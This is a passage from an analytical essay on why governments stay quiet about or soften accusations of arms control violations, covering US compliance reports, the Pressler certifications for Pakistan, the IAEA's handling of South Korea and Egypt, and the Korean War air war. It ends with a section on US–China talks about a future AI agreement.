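A government can also keep quiet about a suspicion for years and then announce it when doing so becomes useful. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test explosion in June 2020. It made the charge the day after New START expired, while arguing that future limits on nuclear weapons should include China. The treaty banning all nuclear tests is not in force, and China has signed but not ratified it, so a test would have broken a norm and a political commitment more clearly than a binding obligation.

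American officials said China had muffled the explosion to hide it from seismic sensors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of such sensors, replied that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. American officials later pointed to a faint signal recorded in Kazakhstan, but the organisation said the signal was too weak to determine its cause. Both sides could be right, since a very small or well-muffled explosion might go undetected. The United States may have needed more than five years to confirm its suspicion, or it may have waited until the charge would help its case for bringing China into negotiations. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct without the intelligence behind the accusation.

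## Compliance reports and verification offices as a check on silence

Since the 1980s Congress has required presidents to report on treaty compliance every year, which leaves them less freedom over when to disclose a suspected violation. It also created a State Department post to oversee verification, and for a while it made aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying that Pakistan had no bomb. These rules have given legislators a good deal of information but have done less to make officials state a conclusion plainly when it would have damaging consequences.

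### What the law requires

Section 2593a of Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the president to send six congressional committees a report on arms control by 15 April each year. The secretary of state prepares it and needs the agreement of the director of national intelligence, but only has to consult the secretaries of defense and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The report must assess how well the United States has kept its own obligations and how well other countries have kept theirs under every arms control agreement to which the United States belongs. It must describe each significant compliance issue and what the government has done about it, estimate the damage to American security and recommend remedies. In 1999 Congress also required the president to identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance, in unclassified form as far as practicable.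 It further required later reports to keep discussing each significant issue until the government has resolved it, so officials cannot simply drop an awkward subject.

The main text is unclassified, but officials may put sensitive material in classified annexes. The annexes, at least, must include a detailed summary of what the intelligence agencies know and have concluded about possible violations. Members of the six committees can therefore compare the analysts' view with the State Department's conclusion soon after the department reaches it. Historians usually have to wait decades to do the same, and the public cannot do it.

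Congress has since given other officials ways around a reluctant State Department. Under a 2014 law, a defense secretary who has substantial reason to believe that the latest report omits a serious case must tell the president. The president must then refer the case to the State Department, which has 60 days to send Congress its assessment. Under a 2015 amendment, if the president misses the April deadline, the director of national intelligence must send the committees a separate assessment by 15 June.

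None of this lets Congress or a court decide whether a violation occurred. A related section of the law requires the Treasury to list people and companies that contributed to a country's noncompliance, and generally bars federal agencies from giving them contracts. But it exempts from the contract ban any country that cooperates closely with the United States on intelligence, "regardless of the extent of the compliance of such country". The exemption does not apply to the annual report, but Congress still wrote into law the kind of favouritism towards useful partners that the report might otherwise expose.

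### Four decades of reports

The first reports, from 1984, dealt only with the Soviet Union, as did a 1985 law on the subject. According to Ford, who oversaw the reports as a senior State Department official, the 1984 edition used the word "violation" for breaches of political promises as well as legal obligations. In the 1985 edition, officials acknowledged that they were reviewing other compliance issues that they would not yet disclose. A 1994 law extended the reports to other countries.

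The government has often missed its deadline. It published no edition between 2005 and 2010, and the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2010) came out in late July, more than three months late. Its findings on Russia were also much less definite than those of 2005, as Ford's quotations from successive editions show:

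| Subject | 2005 edition | 2010 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian germ weapons | Russia maintains an offensive programme, in violation of the convention | Unclear whether Russia has met its obligations | Information does not allow the conclusion that Russia destroyed or converted its old programme |
| Russian chemical weapons | In violation, because its declarations are incomplete | Unable to tell whether its declaration is complete | In noncompliance, after a nerve-agent attack in Britain |
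| Nuclear testing | Not covered in the public text | No sign that any nuclear power broke its moratorium | Russia has conducted experiments that produced a nuclear yield |

The 2010 edition appeared while the Senate was considering New START, so the Obama administration had a motive to describe Russia gently. But the Trump administration, which was eager to criticise Russia, still used cautious language about germ weapons in 2020. In 2021, shortly after President Biden extended New START, the State Department again stated flatly that Russia had an offensive programme. Politics alone does not explain that sequence. Analysts had good reason to be more careful after the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and they may later have obtained better evidence.

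In *Annual Compliance Report*, Heritage Foundation analysts Spring and Dodge (2012) complained that the 2012 edition of the US government's compliance report was about a third as long as the 2005 one and reached very few firm conclusions. They noted that a Pentagon official had told a congressman to look in the report for information about Russian help to Iran's missile programme, but the report did not mention it. They thought the vagueness reflected both the administration's preferences and a shortage of satellites and sensors. Their list of violations that Washington had ignored or tolerated is less reliable, since it includes the Krasnoyarsk radar.

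They were right that the reports left something out about the INF Treaty, though they suspected the wrong missile. Each edition from 2010 to 2013 stated that no INF issues had been "raised in the intervening period", although officials had suspected the 9M729 missile since late 2011. The phrase was arguably accurate, because the reports normally cover the previous calendar year and Washington did not raise the missile with Moscow until May 2013. By then Congress had heard about it in classified briefings, but the public had only this phrase, which most readers would have taken to mean that nothing was wrong.

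The 2019 and 2020 editions drew the opposite complaint. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the 2019 edition added new country profiles on germ weapons, while the previous one had covered only Russia. It also said Russia had conducted nuclear tests with a yield at some time between 1995 and 2018. The public reports from 2014 to 2018 had mentioned the testing moratoriums without assessing whether anyone was keeping them, and the last two of those editions had referred readers to classified material. Officials may have known for years about tests they did not disclose, or the Trump administration may have promoted an uncertain judgement because it wanted fewer limits on American weapons.

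The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* leaned towards the second explanation. It pointed out that the department stated in its 2020 report that Russia had conducted experiments with a nuclear yield, then admitted that the United States did not know how many, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. The department wrote only that it could not rule out forbidden activity at China's test site, and it put the evidence on both countries in a classified annex. The federation argued that the administration was using the report to justify leaving treaties. The federation supports arms control and opposed those withdrawals, but its point about the thin public evidence does not depend on its politics.

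The charge against China became specific only in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, made it on social media, according to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). At a conference in Geneva about two weeks later, another official presented what he described as newly declassified details, including a seismic magnitude of 2.75. If those details were secret until then, earlier compliance reports could have included them only in a classified annex. The annual report had let the government keep the charge on file until it chose to use it.

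The April 2025 edition of the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* is 51 pages long. It covers American compliance first, then other countries' nuclear obligations, starting with New START.

### An office for verification

Congress abolished the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999 and moved its work into the State Department. Some senators feared that nobody there would argue for strict verification when diplomats wanted an agreement, so in November 1999 Congress required the secretary of state to name an assistant secretary for verification and compliance. The department set up a bureau for the new official in 2000.

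The post's powers, set out in section 2652c of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, look almost like a response to Kissinger's "hold" on intelligence in the 1970s. The assistant secretary drafts the compliance findings in the annual report and represents policymakers in dealings with the intelligence agencies on these subjects. The assistant secretary may also attend any interagency group that reviews policies directly related to compliance, unless a more senior State Department official sits on it. The president can exclude the assistant secretary on national security grounds, as can the intelligence chief and the secretaries of defense and energy when a group handles exceptionally sensitive secrets. Any official who does this must tell Congress in writing, which nobody had to do in 1973 when the American commissioner in Geneva had not seen the report on Soviet silos.

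Another section of Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of state to tell Congress how far each completed agreement can be verified. The secretary must assume that the other side will use every method of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit. This at least makes the State Department think about cheating before its officials have a record of good relations to defend.

The bureau was never fully independent. Its head reported to an under secretary who also supervised arms control negotiations, and within ten years the separation between verifying and negotiating had largely disappeared. Rose Gottemoeller became assistant secretary for verification in 2009 and led the New START negotiations at the same time. In 2010 the department moved its arms control work into the bureau. The lead bureau for the 2024 report was the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability,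 whose name no longer included verification or compliance (U.S. State Department, 2024).

In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio's reorganisation merged that bureau with the one for nonproliferation. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told the Senate that the two had often been "at odds with each other" and were now "integrated, aligned, and complementary". The merger may speed up decisions, but it weakens a check on muted responses, because two bureaus that disagree are more likely to bring a problem to the secretary's attention.

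The U.S. Code's *Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance* still provides for the verification post. The secretary of state can give the title to any suitable assistant secretary, including one who also conducts negotiations, so the merger did not necessarily break the statute. Christopher Yeaw, who runs the combined bureau, presented the details of the alleged Chinese test in Geneva in February 2026. He met Russian officials the same day and was due to meet Chinese officials the next, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). An official with both jobs has a reason to soften a charge when talks are going well and to sharpen it when he wants to pressure the other side.

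One argument for combining the jobs of negotiating and verifying a treaty is that someone who will later have to check it may insist on clearer rules. The SALT disputes showed how much trouble unclear rules can cause. But a government that combines the jobs needs someone else who can disagree with the compliance findings. In the United States, that is now mainly the director of national intelligence, whom the president appoints and can dismiss.

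### Pakistan and the yearly certificate

The annual report carries no automatic penalty. Congress tried a stricter rule for Pakistan, which would stop aid unless the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear device. Pakistan never joined the NPT, so its weapons programme did not violate that treaty, but it did break promises that its military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, had made to the United States.

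After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years, and Congress waived an earlier law that would have blocked the money because of Pakistan's uranium enrichment. Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn later sought a tougher condition that would have required the president to certify that Pakistan neither had a nuclear bomb nor was developing one. The administration knew it could not truthfully certify this, so it supported a weaker version, named after Senator Larry Pressler, which became law in August 1985.

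For every year of aid, the Pressler Amendment required the president to certify in writing that Pakistan did not "possess" a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would come to possess one. The law did not define "possess," so a country could make every part of a bomb, keep the parts in different buildings, and claim not to possess a device. Rabin had made a similar argument about the word "introduce" in 1968.

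| Year | What was known or suspected | The president's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Pakistan had enriched uranium beyond the 5 per cent limit that Reagan had asked Zia to observe | Certified in October |
| 1987 | American police arrested a man trying to export a special steel for Pakistan's enrichment programme | Certified in December |
| 1988 | Reagan warned Congress that future certifications might be difficult or impossible | Certified in November |
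| 1989 | Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto promised that Pakistan had no bomb, and it reportedly stopped making bomb-grade uranium | Certified in October |
| 1990 | Analysts concluded that Pakistan had made the cores of nuclear weapons | Did not certify |

In 1986 Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned the White House that Zia had lied and would decide he could lie with impunity if Washington did nothing. That November the *Washington Post* reported that Pakistan had enriched uranium to weapons grade and tested the explosives for a bomb. Richard Kerr, deputy director of the CIA when the certificates stopped, told the journalist Seymour Hersh in 1993 that the intelligence would have justified withholding the certificate from 1987 onwards.

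Presidents defended the certificates by relying on the law's exact words. The White House told Congress that the test was whether Pakistan possessed a device, not whether it was trying to become able to build one. This was a fair reading of the text, which the administration had lobbied for with this distinction in mind. The certificates were probably not lies in the narrow sense, but they were more reassuring than the analysts' assessments, so they fit the definition of a muted response.

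The second half of the certificate was harder to defend. By 1988 Pakistan had received American aid for years while its nuclear programme kept advancing, yet Reagan still certified that more aid would reduce the risk of a bomb. His officials argued that a cut-off would remove whatever restraint the aid still encouraged. They may have been right, since Pakistan had a reason not to test a nuclear weapon or openly assemble one while the aid depended on its restraint.

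Richard Barlow, an intelligence analyst, believed that officials were misleading Congress about Pakistan. In 1987, while he worked for the CIA, he told a House subcommittee that Pakistani agents had repeatedly broken American export laws, contradicting a more senior official. By 1989 he was at the Pentagon, where he objected to testimony that Pakistan could not easily use its American F-16 jets to deliver nuclear weapons. He lost his job and his security clearance. Official investigators later disagreed about whether the Pentagon had punished him for speaking up. Whatever the Pentagon's motive was, an analyst who saw what happened to Barlow would have hesitated to correct a superior in front of Congress.

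In October 1990 President George Bush declined to certify that Pakistan did not have a nuclear bomb, and the United States suspended aid worth more than $500 million a year. His officials said Pakistan had taken new steps towards a weapon that spring, during a crisis with India. Many Pakistanis thought the only real change was that Washington no longer needed them after the Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989. Both explanations can be true. Suppose a president loses 10 points if he certifies a country that turns out to have the bomb, and loses the value of the partnership if he refuses. If the partnership is worth 8 points, he will sign until he thinks a bomb is more than 80 per cent likely. If its value falls to 3, he will stop at 30 per cent. A president who thought a bomb 60 per cent likely would therefore sign during the Afghan war and refuse after it, on the same evidence.

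The Pressler Amendment eventually constrained a president, but only after the violation had become harder to deny and the penalty easier to bear. Pakistan kept its programme after the cut-off and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Carnegie and Carson count Pakistan among the programmes that Washington hid to protect the NPT, but the certificates point at least as strongly to the Afghan war as the motive.

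### Undeclared nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt

The IAEA has no war to fight or aid programme to protect, so its inspectors should find it easier to report violations plainly. In 2004 and 2005 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that South Korea and Egypt, both parties to the NPT, had failed to declare nuclear material to the agency as they had agreed. This violated their safeguards agreements, which allow inspectors to check that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

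South Korea disclosed its undeclared nuclear experiments in August 2004, a few months after it had accepted wider inspections. In 2000 a small group of government scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium to an average of about 10 per cent, and in places to 77 per cent, which is not far from the level used in bombs. In 1982 other scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in Seoul. The government said that it had not known about or authorised these experiments. But before the disclosure, inspectors had found suspicious traces at the Seoul site, and South Korea had turned down requests to visit its laser laboratory.

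The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb. The South Korean sample contained about 20 milligrams, less than a millionth of that amount. ElBaradei still called the failures a matter of "serious concern" because of the type of work involved.

The IAEA noticed that papers published by Egyptian nuclear scientists described undeclared nuclear work. Over many years, the scientists had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium in research reactors. Egypt had also failed to declare some imported uranium compounds and a pilot plant that could have been used to separate plutonium, though inspectors found no sign that it had separated any. In February 2005 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian, called the repeated failures a matter of "concern" but did not use the word "serious".

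ElBaradei's reports described in detail what South Korea and Egypt had done, so the secretariat did not hide the facts. The agency's 35-member board of governors then played them down. The IAEA's statute requires the board to report any noncompliance it finds to the Security Council and the General Assembly. In November 2004 the board's chair repeated ElBaradei's "serious concern" about South Korea and praised its cooperation, but the board made no formal finding of noncompliance. It made none on Egypt the following spring either, and so avoided having to report either country.

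Pierre Goldschmidt, the agency's head of safeguards at the time, later argued that the board should have declared both countries noncompliant and reported them. He thought the leniency set a bad precedent because other governments could demand the same treatment. At the same meetings, the United States was pressing the board to refer Iran to the Security Council, and Iran complained of a double standard. The board had respectable grounds for treating the cases differently. Iran had hidden a much larger programme for 18 years, whereas South Korea had reported its own experiments and inspectors saw no sign that they were continuing.

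The board could have included both facts in a finding of noncompliance that recommended no punishment. It had done almost exactly that for Libya in March 2004, when it reported the country's abandoned weapons programme to the Security Council for information only. But South Korea was an American ally and was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. Several governments had an interest in closing the matter quickly. The board discussed the case in private, so it is impossible to say how much those interests influenced its decision.

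### How denials and excuses affect an audience

South Korea admitted the experiments but blamed individual scientists, which seems to have helped it. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt 2025) reports survey experiments on how such replies work. About 2,800 Americans were asked to imagine that news organisations had accused an unnamed foreign government of invading its neighbour or of imprisoning its opponents. In the control group, the government declined to comment. Other participants read one of three replies: a denial, a claim that the rule itself was out of date, or a plea of special circumstances, such as the need to fight terrorists.

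Participants then rated their support for four punishments, including a public demand to stop, economic sanctions and help for the victims. Denials made people less certain that the government was guilty, which lowered support by 0.16 on the combined scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Claiming special circumstances made people less outraged, which lowered support by 0.28, more than three times the effect of whether the accused country was a democracy. Attacking the rule had no clear effect.

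Some participants also read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body. When the experts said that physical evidence and witnesses contradicted a denial, support for punishment returned to the control group's level. When the experts rejected the plea of special circumstances, support recovered by only about 0.1 and stayed below the control group's level. Reminding participants that critics accuse the UN of bias did not significantly change the effect of any rebuttal.

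Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 officials from nine countries, recruited by messaging about 22,000 people on LinkedIn, and found a similar overall pattern. Officials from richer countries such as the United States and Britain responded to special circumstances but not to denials, while those from countries such as India and Nigeria did the reverse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Officials who answer unsolicited surveys also may not be typical.

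Neither scenario involved weapons. A secret laboratory is harder to photograph than an invasion and produces no casualties, so in arms control people may well find denials more believable and feel less outrage initially. The results still suggest that official silence helps violators. If the only government with good evidence keeps it secret, nobody can rebut the violator's denial, and rebuttals work best against denials. The experiments did not test whether people would believe a national government, such as the US government, as readily as they believed UN experts.

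### Which designs constrain a government

The most useful parts of the American law send information to people who do not share the president's incentives. Members of Congress learned of Russia's cruise missile in classified briefings more than a year before the public did, and some of them then pressed the administration to inform NATO. Their complaints mattered because they could delay appointments and withhold money. A reporting duty is much weaker if the readers belong to the president's party, want the same treaty or do not read the annex.

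When a rule requires a penalty after a particular finding, officials are more likely to play down the evidence through their choice of words. The Pressler Amendment led officials to argue about the meaning of "possess", and the IAEA's statute gave its board a reason to avoid the word "noncompliance". In both cases the decision-makers knew the facts fairly well but could not accept the consequence. Congress could have reduced this problem in Pakistan's case by asking the intelligence agencies to answer the factual question and letting the president openly waive the penalty in the national interest. Reagan would then have had to say that the Afghan war mattered more than Pakistan's bomb, which he probably believed.

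An open waiver also has drawbacks. Other would-be violators can infer from it that a useful partner can expect forgiveness, and it would have embarrassed Zia's government when Washington needed it. The certificate was also partly Congress's own way of playing the matter down. Some legislators may have preferred the ambiguity because it let them oppose the bomb and support the Afghan rebels without having to choose.

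A duty to report can also encourage exaggeration, particularly when it covers a single adversary named in advance. The reports of the 1980s had to be about Soviet violations, and the officials writing them had little to lose by including a doubtful one. Several editions included the charge that Soviet nuclear tests exceeded the agreed limit, but Ford, a strong critic of Russia, accepts that later measurements showed the Soviets had not been cheating. The risk of exaggeration is greater when the accuser already wants to leave the treaty, because a finding of cheating then helps the accuser rather than harming it.

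Requiring each public finding to state the intelligence agencies' level of confidence and record any dissent would make it harder for officials to call a probable violation "unclear" or to present a possible violation as fact. Under present law, officials must report the agencies' conclusions but may confine them to the annex. Publishing confidence levels would expose few sources, though it would show a violator roughly how well its concealment was working.

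## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Strong evidence of a clear violation did not reliably lead governments to speak up. The United States made some of its loudest accusations over test yields and yellow rain, where its evidence was weakest. It said nothing in public about Russia's RS-24 missile, which Russia itself had announced. What the accuser stood to lose is a better guide to how it behaved:

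| Case | Private evidence | Rule | What the accuser stood to lose | Sources at risk | Public response | Months from conviction to public finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1969 | Strong on capability, partial on a finished bomb | A norm, not a treaty duty | Support for the NPT, calm at home | Probably | None | No finding | Israel kept its weapons |
| SALT I, 1972–79 | Mixed | Often vague | Détente, SALT II | Some | Private complaints, later a public report | No formal finding | Most practices stopped, but the SS-19 stayed |
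| Test yields and yellow rain, 1980s | Weak | Clear | Little | Few | Repeated accusations | Charge outran the evidence | Yield charge softened, yellow rain charge never withdrawn |
| Krasnoyarsk, 1983–89 | Strong | Clear | Little | Few | Open accusation | About 6 | Radar dismantled |
| Pakistan, 1987–90 | Strong | Vague legal test, no treaty duty | Supply route to Afghanistan | Unclear | Certificates that it had no bomb | About 34 | Aid stopped, programme continued |
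| Germ weapons, 1989–92 | Strong by spring 1990 | Clear | START, German unification, Gorbachev's position | Yes | Private protests | About 20, until Russia's admission | Some visits, military laboratories stayed closed |
| South Korea and Egypt, 2004–05 | Strong | Clear | Board members' ties to both | Few | Facts reported, no verdict | No finding | Neither case went to the Security Council |
| RS-24, 2007 | Strong | Fairly clear | Cooperation on START | No | None | No finding | Russia kept the missile |
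| 9M729, 2011–19 | Strong | Clear, but hard to prove | The INF Treaty, further cuts | Yes | Private complaints, then a charge without details | Under 1 to about 31 | Missile deployed, treaty ended |
| Alleged Chinese test, 2020 | Disputed | A political commitment | Unclear | Probably | Accusation in 2026 | Up to 68 | Unresolved |

The delays are rough estimates because they depend on when officials became convinced. Obama's senior advisers agreed that the 9M729 violated the treaty only weeks before the public finding, but American officials had suspected a violation since late 2011. Historians also judge what a government stood to lose partly from how it behaved, so the pattern may look neater than it was.

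### Comparing similar cases

The Krasnoyarsk radar and the germ weapons programme both violated clear rules, and in both cases the United States had strong evidence and Gorbachev had to decide how to respond. In 1990 the Bush administration was dealing with both at once. It kept up Reagan's public demand over the radar but quietly decided not to let the issue hold up START, and it kept the germ weapons evidence entirely private. This suggests it put the wider relationship ahead of both violations. However, the evidence also differed, since satellites had found the radar while a defector had described the laboratories, and the radar was much easier for Gorbachev to give up.

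Washington's handling of Soviet germ weapons before and after Vladimir Pasechnik defected allows a closer comparison, because the treaty, the accuser and the violator were the same. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union publicly on thin evidence, but in 1990, with a witness from inside the programme, it complained in private. If doubt about the evidence had been the main reason for silence, better evidence should have made Washington more outspoken. Relations with Moscow had improved in the meantime, which probably explains much of the change. American officials also had a new source to protect and had learned from yellow rain how damaging a mistaken charge could be, but neither concern prevented them from repeating the general accusation they had already published.

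The 9M729 dispute helps to separate the wish to preserve a treaty from the need to protect sources, because two administrations handled the same violation. Trump's officials cared less about saving the INF Treaty than Obama's did, and they named the missile and described the tests. Both administrations withheld the proof that linked those tests. Attachment to the treaty may therefore explain why Obama's officials said so little about the charge, while concern for sources explains why the proof stayed secret. But Russia had begun deploying the missile by the time Trump took office, so his officials also had less to gain from discretion.

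Russia had openly declared the RS-24, so neither doubt nor secrecy can explain the American silence about the missile. That leaves a political decision, as Podvig and Woolf call it, but without internal records nobody can say whether Washington wanted to avoid a quarrel or did not mind the extra warheads.

Embarrassment is harder to test as a motive. Carnegie and Carson considered whether the United States hid other countries' nuclear programmes to avoid the humiliation of failing to stop them. They point out that the United States publicised Brazil's and Argentina's programmes without expecting to stop either, and they found almost no discussion of this worry in the documents. The first point is good evidence against the motive, but the second is weaker because officials seldom write down that they are trying to avoid looking foolish. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that American officials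 feared being blamed for letting Israel get the bomb.

### Escalation and the secret air war in Korea

The best evidence that a government hid a rival's conduct to prevent escalation comes from the Korean War. In 1950 a United Nations force led by the United States was defending South Korea against the communist North. On 1 November, swept-wing jets made a surprise attack on the force's pilots near the Chinese border. Russians flew the jets, according to a history by Zhang reviewed in The Washington Times (2003).

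American intelligence soon knew that the Soviets were fighting. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, quotes memos from late 1951 and early 1952 that described a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved and were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Neither the American nor the Soviet government told its public that the two countries were fighting each other.

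The political scientist Austin Carson, Carnegie's co-author, explains this silence as an effort to keep the war limited. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (Carson, 2015) he calls it "tacit collusion", meaning that the two governments cooperated without any agreement to do so. He developed the argument in *Secret Wars* (2018), which identifies two ways a limited war can get out of control. Leaders may face demands at home to retaliate, and each side may misread how far the other intends to go. Secrecy reduces both dangers because the public cannot demand revenge for an attack it has not heard about, and a government that hides its involvement shows its opponent that it wants to avoid an open fight.

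In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020), the reviewer John Schuessler reports that, by Carson's own count, the book's theory correctly accounted for both the decision and the reasons behind it in 12 of 16 foreign interventions. But he sees a tension in the argument, because it is not obvious why leaders should have such trouble preventing a larger war if every major power believes it would be disastrous. He suspects that secrecy worked because the outside powers cared only moderately about who won, so they could hold back.

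Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, doubts that democratic leaders put the national interest so far ahead of their own careers. A president who hides his response to a rival may look passive, and he risks a scandal if the secret comes out. Carson replied that leaders who want to stay in office also have good reason to avoid a catastrophic war, and that a president can show hawkish legislators in closed briefings that he is doing more than he appears to be.

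The Korean evidence is strong because American officials clearly knew about the Soviet pilots and had an urgent reason to fear public anger. But the danger of a wider war cannot fully explain why the US Air Force's official history, published 30 years after the fighting ended, still suggested that the pilots were Chinese. By then, habit, embarrassment or the protection of intelligence methods must have contributed.

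Carson's argument about demands for retaliation applies fairly well to treaties. Carnegie and Carson cite the political scientist Jeffrey Legro for the related point that states may play down a rival's breach to avoid a cycle of tit-for-tat violations. Obama's officials worried about such a cycle over the 9M729. They also briefed Congress in private, as Carson would recommend, but this did not calm the legislators, who learned of a violation without seeing much of a response.

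Carson's claim that secrecy signals restraint applies much less well to hidden weapons programmes. Soviet leaders hid their pilots partly to keep the war small, but they hid their germ weapons so that they could keep building them. An accuser who discovers such a programme has little reason to be reassured by the secrecy.

Secrecy can still limit a violator. Dan Reiter, the third reviewer, notes that a government cannot hide its involvement once it sends too many troops. Similarly, a state that denies having a banned missile may find it awkward to deploy large numbers. That limit gave Washington a reason to stay in the INF Treaty but not a reason to keep quiet, since it could accuse Russia without leaving.

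Treaty violations also usually leave more time for a response than air battles do. The United States accused the Soviet Union over Krasnoyarsk during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, and no military crisis followed. The nearest thing to escalation was Reagan's 1986 decision to abandon the SALT II limits. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. Leaders had other reasons for both decisions, so the risk of escalation is at most a secondary explanation for silence in the treaty cases.

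### What silence bought

Private complaints achieved most when the accuser asked for something specific and could punish a refusal, as the United States could with South Korea in the 1970s. Similar pressure probably helped bring about the 1991 visits to Soviet laboratories, because Soviet leaders feared exposure.

A leak could also destroy a useful bargain. Carnegie and Carson mention a secret 1975 deal in which Brazil agreed to cancel its order for German plants that could extract plutonium, in return for American arms and security guarantees. The American press found out, and Brazil withdrew. A public accusation might have had the same effect, although the deal may not have lasted long anyway if it could not survive publicity.

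Silence sometimes secured a benefit other than compliance. Reagan's certifications for Pakistan protected the supply route to the Afghan resistance, and Washington's silence on the RS-24 kept START running smoothly until it expired. Whether these trades were worthwhile depends on how much one values what the United States received. They were still muted responses, and officials could not easily defend them in public as trades.

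In other cases, silence seems to have achieved very little. Withholding the 9M729's name misled independent experts but not Russia, and Kissinger's hold on the 1973 silo report mainly kept his own negotiators uninformed. The reassuring joint statement on germ weapons in 1992 did lead to more visits, but none to the military laboratories.

Silence can even give the violator some leverage. Carnegie and Carson note that once the United States had helped to hide a nuclear programme, the state that owned it could threaten to reveal it. The enforcer then has to worry about its own exposure as well as the violation, and the longer it keeps the secret, the more embarrassing the secret becomes.

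### What the record leaves out

The most serious gap is concealment that nobody exposed. Historians can study only the secrets that came out, and failures may be more likely to come out than successes. Suppose governments hid 25 violations, and hiding them did some good in 15 cases and none in 10. If 8 of the failures became public but only 2 of the successes did, a historian would find 10 cases and conclude that concealment failed 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 40 per cent. The known cases could also make concealment look more successful than it was, since a hidden violation may have harmed a country that never learned it had been deceived.

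Americans generally did not learn the details of the Soviet air war in Korea for decades, so some hidden treaty violations from the 1990s and 2000s could easily still be secret. Reiter adds that the gaps are not random, because newer and smaller operations leave less evidence, as do those of authoritarian governments. Winter-Levy points out that commercial satellites and private investigators have made some secrets harder to keep. Recent violations that remain hidden may therefore be mostly of kinds that they cannot detect.

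Much of the record also comes from people with opinions about arms control. Koch and colleagues doubt that the United States gained much security from the Interim Agreement, SALT II or the ABM Treaty. They also chose only cases in which nobody disputes the violation and the quarrel lasted for years. This makes the cases easier to compare but leaves out complaints that diplomats settled quickly, which best support quiet handling. Supporters of arms control are tempted in the opposite direction, to count every settled complaint as a success even if the violator got its way.

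Most of the documents are American, because the United States had the best intelligence and has declassified much of it. Podvig and Woolf deliberately left out cases in which Moscow was the accuser. Russia complained in 2000 and 2001 that American target missiles and armed drones broke the INF Treaty, well before Washington raised the 9M729. A history written from Russian files might include American violations that Moscow or America's allies chose to overlook, and those governments may have had different reasons for staying silent.

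Finally, the reasons that leaders give may be excuses. Internal papers are better evidence than speeches, but officials write memos to persuade colleagues and protect themselves. Kissinger's case for hiding Israel's bomb, for example, also suited a president who did not want to confront Israel. A stated motive is more believable when it led officials to do something inconvenient, as when Trump's officials withheld their proof about the 9M729. Presidents' reliance on the exact wording of the Pressler Amendment is less convincing, because it let them keep aid flowing to Pakistan.

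## Who would judge and answer a violation of an AI agreement

As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limited frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a system anyone may build. The United States and China have started a dialogue and promised each other a channel for reporting accidents. Researchers have drafted much stricter treaties that would ban the most advanced systems and that say something about who would detect violations and how others could respond.

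### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

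Talks resumed in 2026. In late September, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries had just held a dialogue on AI, even as President Donald Trump publicly rejected restrictions on it. On 25 September the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government's version, also quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "AI".

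The channel was still unfinished six weeks later. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the governments were setting it up so that either could promptly warn the other about a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called the channel "proposed".

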